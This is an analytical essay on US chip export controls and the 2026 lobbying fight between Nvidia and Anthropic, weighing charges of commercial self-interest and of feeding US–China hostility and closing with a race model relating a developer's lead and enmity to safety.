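Nvidia and AMD lobbied the Trump administration in September to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Banks says that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill in 2025. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run an effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter, a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, helped direct its lobbying. The network's sources say he also spoke several times a day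 to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

These figures may overlap, so they should not be added together. Banks's figure is a politician's claim about one company and one bill, while the larger figure covers an effort that ran at least partly through an association with many members. The figures also do not show how Nvidia's spending compares with Anthropic's. Official lobbying reports give an organization's total for each quarter and list the bills it worked on, but they do not divide the money between bills, and Anthropic lobbies on much besides chips.

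The sums are tiny compared with the sales at stake. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to China in a single quarter of 2026. Even if it had paid for the whole $10.5 million effort, the cost would equal less than half a day of those sales. Access to officials such as Lutnick, which doesn't appear in spending reports, was probably worth more to the company than the advertising and lobbying fees.

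### The defense bill in December 2026

The bills had moved quickly for Congress. In mid-July 2026 senators decided to include all three in the manager's amendment, a package of additions that the leaders in charge of a bill agree on. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report that Banks posted on his website, called this a big win for China hawks. The House passed its own version of the defense bill that month by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. Leaders of the two chambers then had to agree on one text.

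In 2025 the White House helped Nvidia to remove the GAIN AI Act, but it later gave senators technical assistance with the three bills before they went into the package. This was not a promise of support, since agencies often help to draft legislation that the president has not endorsed.

Nvidia's troubles then began to help the bills. Lawmakers were investigating its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, and Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. In November, Reuters judged in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) that the affair would make the new restrictions more likely. Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive for part of that month and was back in the post by November 30. House investigators questioned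 him for more than 11 hours on December 1.

On December 3, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with the rules. Nineteen months earlier, Nvidia had mocked Anthropic's account of chip smuggling as "tall tales". Banks reminded Huang of the campaign against the GAIN AI Act and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks was referring to.

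Shortly before the hearing opened, Scott approved adding the three bills to the defense bill. It was the first time he had signaled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and he was the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed. The scandal may well explain why he gave way, since opposing the bills on the morning of that hearing would have been very uncomfortable, but it cannot explain why they existed or why they had reached the package in July. Concern about losing control of AI seems to have played little part.

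As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text, though they expected to within days. Both chambers still have to pass it, and Trump has to sign it. If it becomes law, it will affect ASML and Tokyo Electron first, whose business in China is largely legal today. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China.

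## The charge of commercial self-interest

It is easy to see what Nvidia would lose from the chip bills. What Anthropic would gain is harder to work out, and the critics who accuse it of lobbying for profit rarely try. Their argument runs:

1. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.
2. Chip controls weaken those developers.
3. Anthropic therefore profits from the controls.
4. It campaigns for them because it profits.
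5. People should therefore discount what it says about them.

Most of the evidence concerns the first three steps. The fourth does not follow from them, because a company can profit from a policy it supports for other reasons.

### Who makes the charge

Kelly Sloan, a Denver public affairs consultant, argues in the Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* (2026) that Amodei calls for regulation of AI models out of a "rent-seeking desire to erect barriers to entry". On chips, Sloan calls Amodei's worry about China valid and disagrees only about the remedy. He would rather make China depend on American chips that are good but not the best.

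Jeff Hunt applies the charge to chip export controls in PJ Media's *Anthropic Wants a Reset. Trump Should Think Twice*. He sees Amodei's comparison of chip sales to arming North Korea as an attempt to push officials into restrictions that benefit Anthropic. He also reports that David Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture, or using regulation to hold back competitors.

Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, also alleges regulatory capture in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026). He points out that Anthropic's competitors rely on the Nvidia chips that Anthropic wants controlled. But the controls apply only to exports, so OpenAI can buy as many Nvidia chips as before, and any competitors the controls hurt would be Chinese.

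Two Chinese scholars, Yao Xu and Guo Borui, make a more careful case in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argue that Anthropic's safety claims and its commercial interests reinforce each other. In their view, warnings about catastrophe advertise Anthropic's skill at safety to investors. They also think compulsory testing would cost Anthropic little, because it already tests its models, but would burden startups, universities and open-source developers. They read Anthropic's support for chip controls as an effort to repair relations with the Trump administration.

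The claim about testing is weaker than it looks. Amodei's proposal covers only models above a compute threshold that few startups or universities reach, and the $25 million a year that Scott Alexander allows for the tests is small for anyone who can afford to train one of these models. The claim also concerns domestic safety rules. Chip controls affect different competitors in a different way, so a commercial motive for supporting them needs a separate argument.

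### What the controls could be worth

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. American law requires companies to tell investors about the main risks to their business, and Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies such offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A warning in the filing therefore shows that a danger is conceivable, but does not show that it drives the company's lobbying. The risk section also would not mention benefits, so it could not reveal whether Anthropic hopes to gain from export controls.

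Anthropic would gain a lot from weaker Chinese competitors if customers were leaving Claude for Chinese models. Anthropic warns investors that other companies can copy its models and launch cheaper products, according to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one cheaper product. Chen Le's article for Tencent News, *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事* (2026), reports that Amazon's cloud service added it on September 18, so companies that buy Claude there can switch without finding a new supplier.

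The better-documented threat comes from OpenAI. In the second week of September, developers using OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years. Large companies switch more slowly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that businesses have built Claude's coding tools deeply into their work and that open-weight models do not replace that integration.

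Chip controls are also of little use against Chinese models that already exist. Amazon can run Kimi K3 in American data centers on chips that no export rule covers. The controls could only weaken or delay its successors. They do little to prevent copying, either. After Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude in June, Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model over the internet "is not exporting the model".

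A second gain would be less pressure on prices. In July, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spend on Claude (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

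Prices have fallen after Chinese releases, as they should if Chinese competition were forcing them down, but nobody has separated that effect from the effect of competition from OpenAI. Chen Le reports that the price businesses actually pay dropped from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) between March and the early autumn, and that Anthropic priced its new Opus 5.5 at 20% less than the previous version. OpenAI had just returned to the business market with GPT-6 at half its former price, and Anthropic would have had to respond to that even without Chinese models.

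The most direct benefit is cheaper and more plentiful chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power and will need more. The company acknowledges in its S-1 filing that export restrictions have already affected how chips are distributed worldwide, and that changes to the restrictions could affect the price of compute.

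According to IFP's projections, the full number of H200s that Washington would allow China to buy equals about 3% of American output in 2026. Large sales of the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip, would have taken about 28%. If factories were already at full capacity, blocking the B30A would have kept a large supply for American buyers, while blocking the H200 would keep very little. Anthropic would have to share either gain with OpenAI, Google and all other chip buyers.

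Yao and Guo stress government favour as the gain. This should appear as contracts, approvals or gentler treatment after the advocacy, but the record since the start of 2026 looks more like the opposite. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

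Being tough on China gave Anthropic little protection in that dispute, though the dispute was not about chips and so doesn't show that chip advocacy made things worse. A company seeking this White House's favour would also have done better to praise the H200 decision than to attack it at Davos. Anthropic may hope for more from Congress, where many members of both parties want tighter controls, but Yao and Guo give no example of a favour it has received there.

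### What the advocacy has cost

Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies cost it revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to an executive. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives its 2025 revenue as $4.585 billion, so every $100 million would be about 2% of that year's sales. The sacrifice is real, but the refusal also keeps Claude away from companies that might copy it, so a purely selfish company might have done the same.

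Nvidia supplies some of Anthropic's computing power and accused the company in 2025 of trying to manipulate regulators. The dispute cost Anthropic little money, since Nvidia agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion in it. Two months later, Amodei still compared Nvidia's sales to selling nuclear weapons, which most executives would avoid saying about a new investor.

Semafor observes that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House have strengthened its reputation for safety among the engineers it wants to recruit. But Anthropic also warns investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its safety views (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Both effects are probably real, but neither can be measured well enough to say which is larger.

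The history of the position is better evidence. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure the AI supply chain, including chips and chipmaking equipment, to keep its lead and keep the technology from bad actors. DeepSeek had not yet released a model, and Anthropic's sales that year were only $41 million. They rose to $386 million in 2024 and more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026. Amodei took the position when Anthropic had almost no sales to protect and kept it as they grew, so it was probably not a response to Chinese competition.

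Anthropic's later requests give much better grounds for suspecting a commercial motive than the original case for chip controls does. By 2026, after Chinese models had become serious competitors, it was also asking for action against distillation and for government help in winning foreign markets. These requests may also serve security.

If profit does shape Anthropic's lobbying, the company cannot easily blame pressure from shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a requirement that the company balance investors' interests against a public benefit. The founders will have more freedom than most executives to pursue unprofitable policies, though they will also own a lot of stock.

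### Why OpenAI and Google did not join in

OpenAI and Google face the same Chinese competitors as Anthropic. The Decoder notes that both have condemned distillation, so they do see a threat. Yet both stayed in the trade association that fought the three chip bills, while Anthropic left. If fear of Chinese competition were enough to make a company campaign for the bills, OpenAI and Google should have done so too.

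Google has its own reasons to hold back on export controls. It designs AI chips and rents out computing power around the world, so rules on chip tracking and remote access would give it more work and fewer customers. Anthropic sells neither chips nor cloud services, so it can support such rules knowing that other companies will have to follow most of them.

This explains OpenAI's position less well, because it sells nearly the same things as Anthropic. OpenAI does depend heavily on Nvidia, which announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in the company. It has also had an easier relationship with the Trump administration, and may have seen no reason to strain it. Or it may not have cared enough about the bills to leave an association that is useful in other ways.

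Companies seem to follow their interests on chip policy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had publicly endorsed the GAIN AI Act and that Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that it supported the bill. Both companies buy very large numbers of Nvidia chips, and the act would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers.

The comparison with OpenAI still counts against the charge. It suggests that Chinese competition alone does not make an American developer campaign for controls, and the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders are the obvious candidate for the other factor. But this inference rests on two or three companies. And because the bills cost Anthropic so little directly, either a fairly weak conviction or a fairly small expected profit would be enough to explain its support.

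### The June order

In June 2026 Anthropic itself became subject to export controls. It released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model available, on June 9. Two days later Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he asked that the government have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. According to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, BIS sent the company a private letter on June 12 restricting foreigners' access to its newest models. The restriction applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for everyone.

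The government worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal in any model built to write secure code, according to Fortune (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models.

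Decker calls Anthropic's protest "rules for thee, but not for me". The company wants controls on Nvidia's product and objects to controls on its own, but the two sets of controls differ enough that someone can consistently support the first and oppose the second. Anthropic wants published rules that keep chips out of China and a few other countries, and it would let allies buy them. The June order cut off Canadians and Britons through a private letter, and outsiders could not examine the evidence. Anthropic had also endorsed the diffusion rule, which controlled exports of the weights of models like its own, although this was an easy concession for a company that keeps its weights secret anyway.

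Part of Anthropic's defence is more awkward because it resembles an argument the company rejects when Nvidia makes it. Anthropic argued that restricting Fable 5 achieved little because customers could get the same ability from OpenAI, much as Nvidia argues that restricting its chips achieves little because China can buy from Huawei. The facts differ, since GPT-5.5 was already on sale, while Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Even so, as soon as its own sales were at risk, Anthropic used the same kind of reasoning as chip sellers.

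Yao and Guo also point out that a company that had spent years warning about dangerous models had to persuade the public, shortly before selling shares, that a reported danger in its own models was small. The security executives' letter suggests that the company was right. But neither the company nor an angry administration was well placed to judge, which shows why Amodei's own proposal relies on outside testers.

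The order does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's business for long. Its annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Anthropic was also singled out only briefly, because the government soon placed export controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Chris McGuire, who supports tight chip controls, took the episode as an argument for a larger lead over China, which would give Washington time to write domestic rules less chaotically. He also complained that Canadians could not use Fable 5 while loopholes still let chips reach China.

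### The open-weight dispute

In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, reports suggested that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter defending such models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting the ban to protect its business. Decker had already written that Anthropic's proposals amounted to "locking Americans out of using Chinese AI products", but did not quote any proposal that would do so.

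A ban would have helped Anthropic far more directly than chip controls do. It would have kept Kimi K3 off Amazon's cloud and immediately removed the cheapest alternatives to Claude from the American market. If Anthropic chose its policies mainly for profit, it should have supported the ban or at least kept quiet. Instead, in a statement Anthropic published in late July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that one would do nothing about the dangers that worried him. His main fear was an authoritarian government, which could do harm with a secret model that no American business used. He accepted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had "never been my goal".

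Denials made under attack are less credible than spontaneous ones, and opposing a ban that most of the industry already opposed did not take much courage. But Amodei's reasoning is consistent with what he had written earlier. It also explains why he would seek to restrict the supply of chips but not the use of Chinese models, a choice that makes more sense for security than for profit.

The measures Amodei does support could still keep some open models off the market. He wants penalties for large-scale distillation, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. He also wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. Open models might fail because users can remove their safeguards, and the strongest Chinese models would then be barred. Amodei says that testing should decide this and that there may be ways to make open models safer. He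 also spoke well of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, which answers much of Yao and Guo's complaint. The result would depend on who writes the tests. If Anthropic helped design a test that its own closed models passed and open ones could not, the critics would have a much stronger case.

### Nvidia and the donors

Nvidia's interest in chip policy is larger and simpler than Anthropic's, because Nvidia sells the controlled chips. Its claims have also tended to follow its interests, most clearly on smuggling.

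Anthropic's mistakes have tended to favour its position as well, including those in its smuggling examples and in Chhabra's figures for the Senate. Nvidia's and Anthropic's claims both deserve checking, and it is a double standard to ignore either company because it has money at stake while taking the other at its word.

Some of Nvidia's arguments are nonetheless good. People who dismissed its warning about Huawei because it came from Nvidia would have missed something important, though the size of the effect is disputed.

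The nonprofits' financial ties to Anthropic come through their donors. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime donor to AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports several of the think tanks, also invested. A donor who holds Anthropic shares gains if the company's competitors are weaker, and so may have a commercial reason to fund research that favours controls.

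The dates limit how much commercial self-interest can explain. CSET began its work on chips in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded, so Anthropic shares cannot have motivated that work. They could have influenced the grants that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures made later, when the shares were worth much more, including those to IFP and IAPS.

Tallinn has also backed groups that a donor trying to raise the price of his Anthropic shares would not choose. He has supported MIRI, which wants to stop the development that makes the company valuable, and he helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in that development. If either group succeeded, his investment would probably lose much of its value.

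The ties will probably grow. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that employees had pledged shares worth billions. Chen Le reports that investors expect the company to be worth more than $2 trillion. If even a small part of that money goes to AI safety, directly or through a foundation, the think tanks that advise Congress on chips may come to depend on Anthropic's share price, whether or not their researchers own shares. Think tanks should disclose donors' holdings in their papers on chip policy, as medical researchers disclose payments from drug companies.

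### When a motive should lower trust

A selfish motive cannot make a sound argument unsound, and once someone has checked the premises and the reasoning, the motive gives no further reason to doubt the conclusion. Anyone can check IFP's estimate of the American advantage in compute, for example, and they will get the same answer whether they own shares in Anthropic or Nvidia.

Much of the debate can't be checked this way, so people must decide how far to trust the speaker. That should depend on how much more likely the speaker is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the controls are working. If a neutral researcher has a 90% chance of reporting that they work when they do and a 20% chance when they don't, that report should raise your estimate to 82%. If a company that profits from the controls has a 95% chance of saying they work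 when they do and an 80% chance when they don't, its report should raise your estimate only to 54%. These percentages are made up, but the effect is general. The company's report is still slight evidence that the controls are working, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that they aren't.

By the same reasoning, people should give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Examples include Amodei's admission that a lead of more than two years was not feasible and Huang's acknowledgement that smugglers were taking Nvidia chips into China.

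Readers should be most skeptical of claims that outsiders cannot check, such as Anthropic's count of distillation exchanges and Chhabra's estimate of how much distillation shortened the American lead. Both claims support measures that would protect Anthropic's products. Anthropic could earn more trust by showing its logs to outside auditors, much as it has agreed to let outside evaluators examine its models.

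## The charge of feeding US–China hostility

A company can believe every word of its warnings about China, earn nothing from them, and still do harm by issuing them. This is the second charge against the safety advocates, and many of the people who make it share the advocates' fears about AI. It has four links:

1. Advocates describe AI as a decisive contest between the United States and China.
2. The American government adopts the description and acts on it.
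3. Beijing notices and responds in kind.
4. Both countries build faster and take less care, which is the danger the advocates wanted to reduce.

### Whether China was racing

The journalist Garrison Lovely made an early version of the charge in November 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had just recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all mental work. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, Lovely writes that the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States build it.

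Lovely also discusses China's 2017 AI plan, which American hawks often quote because it aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the Chinese AI industry, which Lovely calculates is about $190 billion in today's money. A commercial forecast already put the Chinese market at $155 billion by 2030, so the target looks like ordinary industrial policy. He compares Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles, though it had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

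Lovely claims only that the commission had no evidence that China was racing, not that he knows it wasn't. He was also criticizing a congressional commission, not a safety group. The article shows how a weak claim about China can spread, but it reveals little about Anthropic's part in spreading such claims.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as saying that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He argues that almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the race narrative, that many of its promoters profit from it, and that the companies really racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other.

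*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, sets out evidence that the Chinese government is not racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI, but Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

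The controls themselves may explain some of this evidence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale makes little sense for Chinese companies because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Their modest spending may therefore reflect what they can buy as well as what they want.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the newest version of the charge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They name three dangers for a country that races to superintelligence: it may lose, it may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI. They consider a deliberate attack on a rival's AI program unlikely while both countries have nuclear weapons, though they think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. They say China does not yet appear bent on racing, at least in public. They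 cite both Lovely and Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the three versions are not independent.

Together these sources make a good case that Beijing had no crash program to build superintelligence. That is a strong objection to an American Manhattan Project but a weaker one to chip controls, because the buffer argument requires only that Chinese companies stay close behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that they can. Even a Chinese company that only copies American advances leaves American companies little time for safety work.

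The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose reply Lovely published with his article, asks what the United States would do if it built AGI a year or two before China. Its success would show everyone that AGI is possible and alarm Beijing into a race that had not existed before. Gwern sees no plan for using the lead other than sabotage, war, a deal or simply enjoying the economic growth. Anthropic would use it to set international rules, but Washington would have to persuade a badly frightened Chinese government to accept them.

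### How far Washington adopted the description

American companies were using China to win arguments in Washington before Anthropic existed. Transformer traces the practice to 2017. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman warned intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public funding so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

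*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how competition with China became an argument against safety rules in general. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, though it never became law. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Anthropic wants compulsory testing, so it does not oppose safety rules in general, but it shares the main premise of those who do, that falling behind China would be a disaster. A politician who accepts that premise can easily decide that safety rules would slow the United States down too much.

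In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from RAND. A group of democracies would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become democratic and share in the benefits or face a military with far better AI. Transformer calls him a key player in spreading such ideas.

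The Biden administration was receptive to the idea of racing to superintelligence. Its senior officials told Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. Even so, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argued in Biden's last month in office that the idea had not yet significantly changed military or industrial policy. Most of Washington wanted to stay ahead in technology generally.

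The Trump administration uses the language of a race even more freely. Its AI Action Plan says that the country must win "just like we won the space race", a comparison that Lawfare criticizes because AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. But Trump's officials mostly use this language to mean selling American technology to the world. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

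The second link therefore holds for the language but only partly for the policy. Anthropic cannot have caused a policy it publicly attacked, such as selling H200s. But it lent technical authority to the idea that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, and it could not control how officials used that idea. In September, Trump used it to reject Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Someone can also support the controls without using hostile language about China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. If he is right, Anthropic could drop much of what offends Beijing and still ask Congress for the same three bills.

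### Ding's seven objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, responded to Anthropic's 2028 paper about two weeks after it appeared. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, compares the company to a church and lists seven assumptions that he thinks it accepts on faith.

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so it thinks the next few years will settle the competition. Ding replies that people in his field have been telling him since 2017 that AGI is two years away. Amodei's forecast has indeed slipped by about a year since early 2025. In January 2026 he wrote that such AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.

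Ding's objection is much weaker now than it was in May, because the technology has also advanced. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The same month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

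A reader's comment under Ding's article objected that he had barely considered AI that speeds up its own development. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI helps with the research. The date of full automation is still uncertain, and Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November, gave a median estimate of 2040. Anyone who agrees with Erdil has more reason than Anthropic to worry that the controls will speed up Chinese chipmaking, since China would have many years to benefit.

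Anthropic claims that a government could put a new military ability into use "in weeks, not years", but Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that armies and economies took decades to absorb them. Even at OpenAI, when AI wrote all the code for a product in an experiment, three engineers for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after it.

Recent business figures support him. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and McKinsey's August survey found that the share of companies seeing any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%. The best reply is that some dangerous uses don't require an army to reorganize. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed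 run, at a median cost of $168, though nobody was defending the network. A small team of hackers could use such a model as soon as they had access to it. Anthropic's claim of "weeks" is therefore believable for cyberattacks, but much less so for drone swarms.

In Anthropic's bad scenario, China uses AI better than the United States even though Chinese models are slightly behind. Ding points out that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. He also finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and civilian industries.

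China might do better with AI than it did with cloud computing, because Beijing has made adoption its main goal and the country has plenty of factories and industrial data. But this is only a possibility, whereas Ding has evidence from past technologies. His argument is also a problem for other critics, who treat China's interest in adoption as a sign that it is not racing. If adoption matters more to national power than invention does, China is competing in the more important area.

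Ding does not think China would spread authoritarian rule around the world if it caught up with the United States in AI. He thinks expecting Chinese technology to make other countries repressive repeats the mistake of expecting the internet to make China, Russia and Iran democratic. He also doubts that the world will divide into American and Chinese systems. Perplexity, an American AI company, already offers its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

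Ding is right here. Anthropic based its recommendations on two scenarios and left out the futures least favorable to those recommendations. This weakens the defense that a pair of scenarios can clarify a choice without covering every possibility.

Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to get access to an AI that can find and penetrate critical American infrastructure by itself. Ding grants this argument "some validity". Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a company to tell the government first, but they are vague about whom they cover, and the responsible ministry may be unable to handle the volume of reports. He also doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

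Those gaps matter less than he suggests, because Beijing has other ways to make a company cooperate. American officials usually cite the National Intelligence Law. If Beijing badly wanted such a model, an ambiguous reporting rule probably wouldn't stop it.

Ding thinks Anthropic is a poor judge of other people's copying because it had recently agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it pirated half a million books. He also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's warning that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt American developers.

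The first point is about hypocrisy and has no bearing on whether the copying happened. ABC News reports that in September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The accusation therefore depends less on Anthropic's word, but this does not show that Chinese companies *depend* on distillation, the assumption Ding was questioning.

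**Less caution in a close race**

Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a well-known mathematical model of an AI race, but the model supports a different objection from the one he makes.

### A model of lead and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

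A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen s, the second team can do one of two things:

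- Let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e).
- Cut its own safety to just below s − D and finish first, which is worth almost s − D.

The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s − D is no greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

If D is 0.3 and e is 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The second team gets 0.2 from either choice, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.8, the second team would get 0.32 by waiting and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

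Now suppose chip controls lengthen the lead to 0.4 but also make the two sides more hostile:

| Situation | Lead, D | Enmity, e | Leader's safety, D/e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Longer lead, same enmity | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Longer lead, more enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Longer lead, much more enmity | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 56% |

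The lead has grown by a third, so enmity can also grow by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8, before the benefit disappears. Until safety reaches its maximum, a longer lead helps only if enmity grows by a smaller proportion than the lead does.

Advocates can reply that enmity cannot exceed 1 in the model, so a lead of 1 allows complete safety however much the teams hate each other. One unit of lead is the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Nobody knows whether that would save a developer closer to one year or three. Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough if it saved one year, but if it saved three, the same lead would be only 0.33 to 0.67 units, and hostility would still matter a great deal.

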